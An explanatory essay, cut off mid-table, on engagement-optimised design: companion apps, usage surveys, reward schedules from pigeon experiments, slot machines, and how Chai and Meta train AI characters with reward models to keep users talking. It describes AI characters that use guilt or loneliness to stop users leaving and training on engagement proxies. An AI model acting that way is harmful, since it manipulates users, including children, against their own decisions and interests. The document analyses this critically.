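# Engagement-optimised design, variable rewards and the ethics of AI characters built to hold attention

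## What it means to design for engagement

A companion app is an app that a company sells mainly for a continuing relationship with one or more AI characters. Users chat with the characters by text, and some say goodbye before closing the app, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins with a short exchange in which the user writes that it is time to head out, and the character replies that it wants to say one more thing before the user goes.

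A friend might reply to a goodbye in the same way and mean nothing by it. But the reply also keeps the user in the app for another message or two, and the company may earn more when people stay. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, describes the goodbye as "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", which makes it a tempting moment for any business that depends on engagement. People disagree about whether such a reply is wrong, and those who think it is disagree about what makes it wrong.

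### Measured use

App companies use "engagement" to mean measured use of a product, such as the days on which a person opens it, the minutes they spend and the messages they send. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product after a given number of days, and churn is the share who have stopped. If 1,000 people install an app and 200 of them still use it thirty days later, its thirty-day retention is 20% and its churn is 80%. These numbers don't show why people stayed. The app logs the same hour whether someone stayed because the conversation helped or because leaving felt rude.

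Companies raise these numbers largely by testing. In an A/B test, a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. One group might get a reminder at eight in the evening while the other gets none. If more of the first group come back the next day, the company keeps the reminder. A company that runs hundreds of these tests and keeps the winning versions will move its product towards whatever holds users' attention, even if nobody there can explain why it works. Apps had notifications, endless feeds and unpredictable rewards long before they had chatbots.

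Some of the designs that win on engagement will be dark patterns, which are interfaces or messages that steer users against their own interest for the designer's benefit. A cancel button placed four menus deep is an example. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), a screen-by-screen study of five companion apps, uses a definition under which the designer's intent is irrelevant. This matters more for AI characters than for cancel buttons, because someone had to decide where to put the button, but quite possibly nobody wrote the character's parting line.

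### How a language model comes to play a character

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It can continue a passage in almost any voice. An AI character is a persona that such a model plays, with a name, a manner and often a backstory. The simplest way to make one is to put a written description before the conversation, for example that Mara is 31, repairs boats and teases people she likes. The model then produces lines that such a person would plausibly write. The character appears to remember because the app sends the conversation back to the model with each turn, often with stored notes about the user.

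Rauh and colleagues found that users of many companion apps could set a character's looks, gender, age, background story and even its "thoughts". Replika gives each user a single character after a long opening survey about the user's wishes and mental health. Nomi lets users describe a character in free-text boxes. HiWaifu and Linky rely more on marketplaces of ready-made characters.

The description defines who the character is supposed to be, but the model could still give many different replies. Companies can use a reward model to influence which one users see. They collect data on which replies people prefer, or on what people do after reading them, and train a second model to predict that reaction to new replies. The company can then generate several candidate replies and send the one with the highest predicted score, or train the first model further until it produces high-scoring replies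 without this selection. Replies tend to become more pleasing if the score predicts a thumbs-up, and more likely to get an answer if it predicts another message from the user. Since 2023, companies have published accounts of training characters on scores that predict whether users will keep responding.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on the same kind of model as companion apps, but the products are different. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule wants to be finished soon, whereas a companion app has no task to finish, and its advertising promises a friend or a partner. People don't keep strictly to these uses, though. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, most of them on ChatGPT. Of these users, 19% had given their chatbot a name and 16% had customised its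 personality. Developers have moved towards companionship too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how far they showed personality, simulated feeling and acted to build a bond with the user. The ratings rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

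### How the products earn money

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and many combine them. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements at the time. All six except Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to some public purpose besides profit.

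Of the ways these apps make money, advertising is the most directly tied to use. According to Rauh and colleagues, HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time a user opens a chat and shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time the user closes one. Users also buy in-app currency, in the form of coins or tokens, with real money and spend it inside the app. People who stop using the app don't buy any, so companies have a reason to encourage daily visits. Linky gives users new tasks every day and has a game centre with small slot-machine games.

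A subscription company's revenue depends on churn, the share of subscribers who cancel each month. If that share is a constant *c*, the average subscriber makes 1/*c* payments. At a hypothetical price of $10 a month and a monthly churn of 25%, the average subscriber pays four times, or $40 in total. Reducing churn to 20% raises the total to $50 without the company having to find new customers.

Longer use does not always make a company more money. Every reply costs money to compute, so a subscriber on a flat fee who chats for six hours a day may be less profitable than one who chats for ten minutes. The company needs both to keep subscribing, and time spent matters mainly because someone who has stopped opening an app has little reason to keep paying for it. De Freitas and colleagues describe a market in which many apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their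 users in the long run. A company with that problem has good reason to take an interest in the moment when a user says goodbye.

According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary of *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of people who use AI for social or emotional purposes said that their bot sometimes wants to keep them talking. This impression is not limited to companion apps, since 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with user-made characters.

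### How many people use AI for companionship

Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Published estimates of the share of American adults who use them range from 3% to 35%, mostly because the surveys counted different things.

The lowest figures come from the largest of the American surveys. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,119 US adults from the Pew Research Center's standing panel, mostly online, between 17 and 23 February 2026. About half (49%) use chatbots, but only 4% use them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Character.ai, the only companion app among the seven products on the questionnaire, was used by 3%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which breaks down the same survey by age, reports higher rates among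 adults under 30, with 7% using chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support.

Rainie and Husser found that 27% of adult internet users had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, of which entertainment was by far the most common. Their data came from a YouGov online panel surveyed between 18 and 22 May 2026. A fifth of this group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of online adults and close to Pew's figure for companionship. Character.AI users made up about 2% of online adults. The two surveys therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest.

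Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is harder to reconcile with either. In this survey of 1,000 US adults, dated 11 May 2026, with respondents recruited by post, text message and online, 35% said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. The 35% includes people who tried an app once and stopped, and some respondents probably counted ChatGPT. Questions that name the product are better for separating companion apps from assistants.

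British figures show a similar split between general-purpose and companion models. Before a month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, about their habits. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. More than ten times as many had used a general-purpose model as had used one made for companionship. The sample may overstate usage because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for a study.

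Surveys of teenagers diverge even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), also from Pew, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 online, recruited through their parents, from 25 September to 9 October 2025. It found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers by the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, had reported that 72% had used AI companions at least once and 52% used them a few times a month or more. Its definition included ChatGPT or Claude used "as companions", which a teenager could reasonably take to cover a lot of idle chat. The 72% is therefore not a measure of how many teenagers use apps like Replika, though it is widely quoted as one.

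Common Sense Media's newer survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), drops the word "companion" and has questions about particular uses instead. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% (roughly a third of all the children) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of all the children would take such problems to a chatbot before a person. None of the three youth surveys gives a usable figure for companion apps alone.

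### Four views of the same reply

One view is that engagement shows how much people value a product, because people who are free to leave but keep coming back give better evidence of its worth to them than any outsider could. On this view, a company that raises engagement is, other things being equal, giving people more of what they want. Exceptions include cases where users are deceived or too young to choose.

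A second view is that the wrong lies in manipulation or exploitation. On this view, what matters is whether a reply gives the user a reason to stay or uses guilt, curiosity or loneliness to get round a decision they have already made. Using those feelings in this way can wrong someone even if they lose only a minute.

Others say the mistake is in the training target. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal, and a model trained hard on a proxy will learn behaviours that raise it without helping the user, even if nobody at the company intended them.

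On the fourth view, the character is a product that can be unsafe, like a heater that tips over too easily. The test is whether the design foreseeably injures people in ordinary use and whether the company could have built a safer one. Neither good intentions nor users' enjoyment is a defence.

People who hold these views can object to the same case for different reasons. Suppose a fourteen-year-old says goodbye at one in the morning, the character replies that it will be lonely, and the child stays another half hour. Someone who takes engagement as evidence of value can object because a child's staying up proves very little. The critic of manipulation objects to the guilt, the critic of the training target to a system that scores the extra half hour as a success, and the safety critic to a foreseeable loss of sleep that a simple design change would have prevented. They may disagree about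 a fifty-year-old who talks to a character for three hours every evening, has never had a reply that played on guilt, and says she would hate to give it up. Someone who takes engagement as evidence of value sees a satisfied customer, and the critic of manipulation may find nothing wrong with the replies. The critic of the training target still wants to know whether she is better off than she would have been without the character, and the safety critic whether the habit is harming her sleep or health.

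## How variable rewards, habits and retention funnels work in apps

Designers often say unpredictable rewards bring people back to an app, an idea that comes from experiments in which pigeons pecked for grain.

### Four schedules of reward

In the standard experiment, a pigeon stands in a box with a small disc on one wall and a food tray below it. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner reported in his essay *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* that a single helping of grain straight after a peck makes the bird peck more often for as long as it stays hungry. Psychologists call the grain a reinforcement, meaning a consequence that makes an action more frequent. A schedule is the rule for which pecks bring grain. Ferster and Skinner compared many schedules in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), using about 70,000 hours of recordings. They usually put only two birds on a given schedule and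 used no statistics, relying on differences large enough to see in a graph.

On a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of pecks. With 40 pecks per reward, a bird paused for a few seconds after eating and then pecked four to six times a second until the next reward. Pauses were longer when more pecks were required. One bird that needed 120 pecks sometimes waited as long as two hours before starting again.

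On a fixed-interval schedule, a bird gets food for its first peck after a set time, such as five minutes, and earlier pecks have no effect. The birds nearly stopped pecking after each meal, then sped up to a moderate rate as the next one came due. On a variable-interval schedule, the wait changes unpredictably around an average, so food may be ready at any moment. Birds on this schedule pecked at a moderate and fairly even rate.

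Writers on apps usually have in mind the variable-ratio schedule, which rewards a bird after a number of pecks that varies unpredictably around an average. One bird, rewarded after an average of 110 pecks, pecked about four times a second for most of a session.

To test whether pigeons peck faster on a variable ratio simply because they eat more often, Ferster and Skinner linked two boxes in separate rooms. Each time a bird on a variable ratio earned food, the second bird's next peck also earned food. The two birds therefore ate equally often, but the second was in effect on a variable interval. By the fourth session the variable-ratio bird was pecking two to three times a second and its partner just under once. A second pair didn't repeat the result. Its variable-ratio bird almost entirely stopped pecking at first, and after retraining the two birds pecked at about the same overall rate.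 Later work supports the result from the first pair. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, gives results from four pigeons that worked on both schedules with food roughly matched, and they pecked faster on the variable ratio across most of the range.

Baum's equations show how much the two schedules differ in what extra work achieves. If a bird pecks *B* times a minute and needs *N* pecks per reward on average, it earns

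*R* = *B*/*N*

rewards a minute. Doubling the pecking doubles the food. On a variable interval with an average wait of *t* minutes, the formula is

*R* = 1/(*t* + *a*/*B*)

where *a* is 1 if the pecks come at random and higher if they come in bouts. Take *N* = 60, *t* = 1 and *a* = 1. A bird that goes from 60 pecks a minute to 120 raises its income from 1 reward a minute to 2 on the ratio schedule, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 on the interval schedule.

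According to Baum, researchers have puzzled since the 1950s over why pigeons peck faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. He objects that saying the birds work harder when more pecking brings more food describes the result without giving a mechanism. Ferster and Skinner suggested that pigeons peck in bursts. On a ratio schedule the rewarded peck is likely to fall inside a burst, which strengthens rapid pecking, whereas on an interval schedule the peck after a long pause is the most likely to be rewarded. Baum replies that rewarding pauses should make interval pecking far slower than it is, and that their account doesn't explain the very high rates on ratio schedules.

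It is easier to explain why variable rewards produce steady behaviour. Ferster and Skinner switched one bird from an average of 360 pecks per reward to exactly 360, so the average work per meal stayed the same. By the third session the bird was pausing after most meals, and in the last 70 minutes it pecked only 250 times. Going back to the variable schedule removed the longer pauses. A bird that has just eaten is as far from food as it can be on a fixed schedule, but on a variable one the next peck may bring food. Even so, the same bird once stopped for over an hour on the variable schedule, so its behaviour was only relatively steady.

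The birds also kept pecking long after the food stopped. One that had needed an average of 173 pecks per reward made about 5,000 more at its old rate before it paused. Another, which had previously got food for every peck, made just over 500 during a 17-minute wait for its next reward and was already slowing, though the two birds' training differed too much for a strict comparison. The end of the rewards is probably harder to notice when they have been irregular. Someone who has always won will notice the first loss, but someone with a one-in-ten chance on each try has a 12% chance of losing twenty in a row (0.9²⁰), so a run of twenty losses is weak evidence that anything has changed.

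A company could thin out rewards only so far on this principle. According to Baum, ratio schedules stop working altogether when food becomes too rare, while interval schedules maintain some activity however rare it gets. Baum gives gambling as an everyday example of a variable-ratio schedule and checking for an expected email as an example of a variable-interval one. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, people also respond faster when rewards depend on the number of actions and more consistently when rewards are unpredictable.

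### What prediction errors explain

A simple learning rule gives a more exact idea of what unpredictability does. Let *V* be the reward that a person expects from an action and *r* the reward that follows. After each try the expectation changes by the rule

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The difference *r* − *V* is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each prediction error changes the expectation *V*.

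Suppose one app gives a coin every time a user opens it, and another gives four coins a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Both average one coin per opening. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and an initial expectation *V* of zero, the first app's user comes to expect 0.1 coins, then 0.19, then 0.27, and eventually very nearly 1. At *V* = 1, the error is zero and the expectation stops changing. For the second app's user, *V* = 1 still leaves an error of +3 after a win, which raises the expectation to 1.3, and −1 after a blank, which lowers it to 0.9. These errors average zero (¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1), so the expectation keeps moving around 1.

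Both apps have the same long-run value, so a user who chose by *V* alone would on average have no reason to prefer the second. Under this rule, then, the endless errors don't explain why variable rewards are compelling, though people often assume they do. Something else must make surprise attractive, possibly that people learn more from wins than from blanks. If α is 0.2 for wins and 0.1 for blanks, the second app's value averages 1.6 in the long run instead of 1, while the first app's stays at 1. Swapping the two rates, so that blanks have the larger effect, lowers the second app's value to about 0.57 and makes it less attractive than the first.

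The rule also doesn't explain the pigeons' persistence. If the coins stop when *V* is 1, the expectation falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, at the same pace for both apps. A better theory would have to account for the user's uncertainty about whether the coins have stopped.

Prediction errors became widely known through research on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine cells in monkeys behaved much like the term *r* − *V*. The cells fired when juice came unexpectedly, stopped reacting to the juice once a signal reliably preceded it, and fired less than usual when the expected juice did not come. This is good evidence that dopamine is involved in learning about rewards, but it does not show that a burst of dopamine feels pleasant, or that every unpredictable feature in an app produces a burst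 large enough to matter.

### Wanting, liking and habit

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine would starve beside food unless someone fed them, yet they still licked their lips at the taste of sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but showed no more pleasure in eating it. Berridge and Robinson developed the theory to explain addiction. They propose that repeated drug use makes the wanting system increasingly sensitive to cues associated with the drug, so a person can crave it intensely while enjoying it less.

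If something similar happens with apps, a person could feel a strong urge to open a feed and then find it dull. But unlike a feed, addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, so the theory gives a reason to think this could happen with apps but doesn't show that it is common.

Habits can also separate behaviour from enjoyment. A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action, strong enough that the cue can start the action even when the person isn't seeking the reward. Researchers usually test for one by making the reward unappealing and seeing whether the action continues. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those with little training pressed less. In Adams's experiments,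 extensively trained rats pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

People, like well-trained rats, sometimes keep up a habit when they no longer like the reward. In an experiment published in 2011, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or stale popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, without the usual cues, they ate less of it.

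Dickinson, Adams and a third colleague also found that rats trained on an interval schedule kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted, while rats trained on a ratio schedule cut back. So the schedule that produces the fastest responding may not be the one that forms a habit soonest. On phones, dull, repeated checking for messages might therefore become automatic more easily than playing a game with frequent wins.

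### The Hooked model

Nir Eyal, who had worked in video games and online advertising, combined these ideas into a recipe for product designers. *The Hooked Model*, on his blog Nir and Far, sets out a four-step cycle.

The cycle starts with a trigger. In Eyal's example, a woman named Barbra sees a relative's photograph in her Facebook feed. This is an external trigger, like an email or an app icon. The second step is an action, which the designer makes as easy as possible. Barbra clicks through to Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures. The third step is a variable reward. Barbra finds the picture she came for among many others, some dull and some delightful, and scrolls for 45 minutes. The last step is an investment. She saves pictures and follows other users, which gives the site information about her tastes and her a collection to come back to.

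Eyal argues that after enough rounds, users no longer need the external trigger because a feeling prompts them instead. This feeling is an internal trigger, or what habit researchers call a cue. According to SMU, the Singapore university where Eyal gave a talk, internal triggers are "uncomfortable emotional states that we seek to escape from", including boredom, stress and loneliness. Eyal's example was office workers who check share prices and sports scores between two and four in the afternoon.

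Eyal explains the third step with a fridge. He argues that nobody keeps opening one to see the light come on, but people would if a different treat appeared each time. This isn't quite a variable-ratio schedule, because every opening brings a treat and only the kind of treat changes. Novelty, or Barbra's liking for farm animals and antiques, could explain as much of her 45 minutes as uncertainty does. Eyal also writes that variability multiplies a surge of dopamine, which goes well beyond what the learning rule implies.

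A person who has spent two years saving pictures on a site would lose something by moving to a rival. This kind of investment has no counterpart in the pigeon experiments, because a bird leaves nothing in the box that makes its next session better. Investment may be a stronger reason to stay than any reward schedule, and a sensible one.

Eyal, who defends habit-forming design when it improves people's lives, says he based the model on patterns he observed over his career. Such patterns are easy to find in successful products. Fortune (2017) presented Instagram as a perfect fit for the cycle, but many failed photo apps also had notifications, feeds and profiles to fill in. The model is more useful for describing designs than for showing why they succeed.

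### Slot machines and loot boxes

Gambling companies used variable rewards long before app designers had a name for them. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10*, Skinner calls the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". He says the confirmed gambler shows how a relatively slight net reward can produce a very high rate of activity.

The anthropologist Natasha Schüll spent years among the players and designers of slot machines in Las Vegas. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), Schüll describes an industry that measures success partly by "time on device", which is close to what app companies mean by engagement. Designers replaced levers with buttons, which made each play faster, and made seats and screens comfortable enough for long sessions. They also built machines that pay out small sums often, so that a player's money lasts longer.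 Many regular players told Schüll that they played less to win than to stay in "the machine zone", a state in which they lost awareness of time, money and other people.

This complicates Skinner's account. If players mainly want to stay in the zone, the occasional jackpot matters less than the speed and smoothness of the game, and a big win can even interrupt play. Schüll's evidence comes from interviews and observation, much of it with people who gambled heavily, so it can't show how common the zone is among ordinary players or which part of the design produces it.

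Schüll also explains how designers produce near misses, which are losses that look almost like wins. On a mechanical reel with 20 stops, a single jackpot symbol would land on the winning line 5% of the time and just above or below it 10% of the time. On later machines, a computer chip chooses the stop from a longer list that the player can't see. If that list has 64 entries, with one assigned to the jackpot and twelve to the two stops beside it, the jackpot lands on the line less than 2% of the time and next to it about 19% of the time. The player sees nearly twice as many near misses as on the mechanical reel, although a near miss doesn't change the odds of the next spin.

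A loot box is a prize draw in a video game. The player pays for a virtual box without knowing what is in it. If a box costs $3 and has a 2% chance of containing the item a player wants, getting it takes 50 boxes and costs $150 on average. After 50 boxes, 36% of players still won't have the item, and after 100 boxes, 13% won't. Some games guarantee the item after a set number of boxes. This protects players from the worst luck, but if the guarantee comes at 90 boxes, someone who has opened 80 has a good reason to buy ten more. Some companion apps now have prize draws too.

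### Which app features are variable rewards

The features in the table work in several different ways, and only some depend on unpredictability. However, critics and designers often use "variable reward" for almost anything that brings people back.

| Feature | Variable reward? | How it brings or keeps people |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Yes, in number and timing | Checking may reveal new ones, as on a variable interval |
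| Refreshed feed | Yes, in how interesting the posts are | Each pull of the screen may bring something good, much as on a variable ratio |
| Loot box | Yes | Each purchase has a chance of a prize, as on a variable ratio |
| Near miss | No, it is a loss | It makes a win seem close |
| Streak | No | Missing a day wipes out the count |
| Daily log-in reward | Only if the app draws the prize at random | One visit a day earns it, much as on a fixed interval |
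| Notification | No, though it may announce one | It is a cue to open the app |
| Infinite scroll | No, though the posts may be | It removes the place where a reader would stop |

The common comparison between likes and slot machines fits posting better than checking. Each new post is another chance to attract likes, but checking an old post more often doesn't bring it more likes. If people respond to this kind of reward as pigeons do, they should check for likes at a moderate pace and very persistently. A feed that loads new recommendations with every pull is closer to gambling, because more pulls bring more good posts.

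Streaks are predictable. A user with a 100-day streak on a language app knows that doing tomorrow's lesson will add one day and that missing it will erase all 100. Duolingo, the best-known such app, lets users protect a streak by buying a "streak freeze" with in-app currency. The longer the streak, the more a user loses by missing a day, which can push people to open the app when they don't want to study. It can also get them through a dull week in a course they are glad to finish.

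The features also raise different measures of use. A known daily prize gets people to open an app once a day, but it gives them no reason to stay after collecting it. Infinite scroll can make a visit longer, but it doesn't give people a reason to open the app. Companies therefore tend to combine the features, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible when people use an app more than they want to.

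### Funnels and repeated tests

A retention funnel is the sequence of steps from a person's first visit to regular or paying use, with the share of people lost at each step. Suppose 1,000 people install an app. Of these, 600 finish signing up, 300 come back the next day, 120 are still there after a week, 60 after a month, and 12 subscribe. The final number is the product of the rates at each step:

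1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 12

If the later rates stay the same, raising next-day return from 50% to 60% produces 14.4 subscribers instead of 12. Improving any other single step by a fifth would have the same effect. Managers can therefore look for the step that is cheapest to improve, and adding a reminder or a streak usually costs less than making the product better.

The rule that gave the average subscriber 1/*c* payments works for days of use too. With a daily churn of 5%, and counting the first day, expected use is

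1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20 days

At 4% it is 25 days, and thirty-day retention rises from 21% to 29%.

Real churn is seldom constant. If half of an app's new users leave at 9% a day and the other half at 1%, churn on the first day is 5%, which would suggest an average stay of 20 days if it held constant. But the faster-leaving half stay for 11 days on average and the others for 100, so the overall average is about 56. Much of an app's use can come from a minority who stay for a very long time, and a feature that keeps them may be worth more to the company than one that pleases everybody else.

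Companies rarely find a single change that cuts churn by a fifth, but ten changes that each cut it by 2% of its current value have nearly the same effect. Together they would lower daily churn from 5% to 4.1% and raise expected use from 20 days to 24.5. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a test comparing thirty-day retention would need nearly 60,000 people in each group to detect one of these changes reliably. Large companies have enough users to run such tests.

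A/B testing can produce a compulsive feature that nobody intended. Suppose engineers at a photo app start delivering likes in batches to reduce server load. They run an A/B test to check that batching does no harm, and find that people with batched likes open the app more often, so the company keeps the change. A few months later, another team tests batches of different sizes at irregular times, and people open the app most often with the most irregular version. Users now get unpredictable rewards on a schedule that the company has tuned through several rounds of testing.

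If a better search tool and an irregular reward both bring 2% more people back, both pass a retention test. The search tool may even fail if the company measures time spent, because people find what they want and leave. A two-week test will also pick up extra visits but miss users who grow tired of the app after six months and delete it. Companies can guard against this by running longer tests, or by asking users whether they were glad of the time they spent and rejecting changes that lower the share who say yes. These checks take time and sometimes mean dropping a version that raised engagement.

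## How AI characters are trained and designed to keep people talking

A company that runs an AI character can measure which replies keep people talking and train the character to produce more of them. This gives it more control over what people see than the engineers of a photo app have, since they can decide when to deliver likes but don't take the photographs.

### Early methods at Microsoft and Chai

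Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe tuning it to increase the average number of conversation turns per session, which reached 23. They averaged over one to six months of use because replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a single session but put people off coming back. One text conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. The team limited sessions to 30 minutes so that people would take breaks, and worried that users might become addicted to a personality too perfect for any human to have.

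XiaoIce combined hand-written rules with machine learning. Chai, an app whose characters play friends, mentors or fictional figures, took its training labels from users' behaviour. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of GPT-J that had been trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made the replies bland. GPT-J was a small language model even by 2023 standards.

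Paying people to judge replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used 50 million logged stretches of conversation. Under one rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. With *K* = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation count as engaging and the last two as failures. This rule doesn't distinguish users who got bored from users who had to leave. Under another rule, a reply failed if the user pressed the regenerate button to get a different reply to the same message.

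From these labels, the reward model learned to estimate

*R*(*r*) = P(*y* = 1 | *r*, conversation so far)

where *r* is a reply and *y* is 1 if the label is "engaging". At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidates, and the app sent the one with the highest *R*. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same. Sixteen candidates gave longer conversations than four, but cost four times as much to generate.

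Adding a reward model to the chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer. These tests usually lasted about twelve hours. To measure retention, the team followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. The table shows the changes compared with the chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Thirty-day retention |
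|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The well-known 30% gain in retention came with conversations 17% longer, not 70%. Of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all three beat the baseline. Still, what keeps people talking in the moment seems to differ partly from what brings them back a month later.

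The gain in retention also grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues take this to mean that the same fraction of remaining users leaves each day. But in that case the gain would have grown faster and faster, whereas its growth slowed. A mixture of casual and devoted users would fit better.

Factors other than the words also affect conversation length. A one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%. Star ratings were the only label that users gave deliberately, but a reward model trained to predict the top rating had no detectable effect on length, perhaps because 84% of ratings were already the top one.

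### Meta's training cycle

Whereas Chai picked the best responses from a fixed model, Meta retrained its model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The team started with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and stated that its goal was to improve engagement.

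Meta's engineers trained reward models as a stand-in for engagement, which a model can't be trained on directly because no formula connects a small change in its parameters to whether somebody opens Instagram on a given day. They then trained the chat model to score well on the reward models, tested the result on real users, and repeated the process with conversations from the new version.

The cycle starts with logged conversations, from which the engineers remove private material, unsafe material and near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample has to be opening exchanges, since first impressions matter, and no single character can supply more than 3%. Paid annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Most of the training signal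 comes from these annotators rather than from users.

The main reward model gives each reply a score *r*. If *x* is the conversation and the character's description, *y*₁ the reply that the annotator chose and *y*₂ the one they rejected, the training loss is

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the annotator prefers the first reply. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply is two points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13, but if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the loss by pushing the scores of chosen replies above those of rejected ones.

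A second reward model reads both replies together and produces a single score *s*. Its loss is

*L* = −[*t* log σ(*s*) + (1 − *t*) log(1 − σ(*s*))]

where *t* is 1 if the annotator preferred the first reply and 0 if they preferred the second. Meta used the first model's scores in training and both models to check the result, since a chat model that has learned to exploit one may not fool the other.

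Neither is especially accurate. By the end of 2024, the main reward model agreed with annotators on 75% of pairs from logged conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier versions agreed on only 50 to 55% of pairs from live chats collected after their training, which is one reason Meta kept collecting new judgements.

The engineers train the chat model next. For each logged conversation, a model writes several candidate replies, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it passes a threshold. The chat model learns to imitate these examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The engineers then make small fixes to safety and style using pairs of good and bad replies. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones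 more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its earlier version.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates only the next reply, not the rest of the conversation. It therefore has no direct way to learn a plan that produces results twenty messages later, though it can learn habits that do. Using conversations from the latest version's users for this training, instead of earlier ones, raised use per active user by 10.6%.

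### Breadth, depth and eight public versions

The cycle ends with a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of users on the new version and 10% on the current one. Nie and colleagues report two results. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a person used the characters:

breadth = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (days on which user *i* was active / 7)

Here *n* counts everyone in the group, including people who never opened a chat. Engagement depth leaves those people out:

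depth = Σᵢ *S*ᵢ / (number of users with *S*ᵢ > 0)

where *S*ᵢ is a person's total use during the week, such as the number of messages they sent.

Suppose that, in a group of ten people, one sends 100 messages spread over all seven days of a week, three send ten messages each on a single day, and six send none. The group is active on 10 of 70 possible person-days, so breadth is 14%. The four active users send 130 messages, so depth is 32.5 messages per active user. If two of the occasional users stop, breadth falls to 11% but depth rises to 55, although nobody is sending more messages. A rise in depth is therefore more convincing evidence of heavier use when breadth hasn't fallen.

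The table shows how each measure changed compared with the version then in use. It also shows the win rate, which is how often the main reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's. Meta calculated the win rate separately for conversations with the public and for internal ones with staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
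| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
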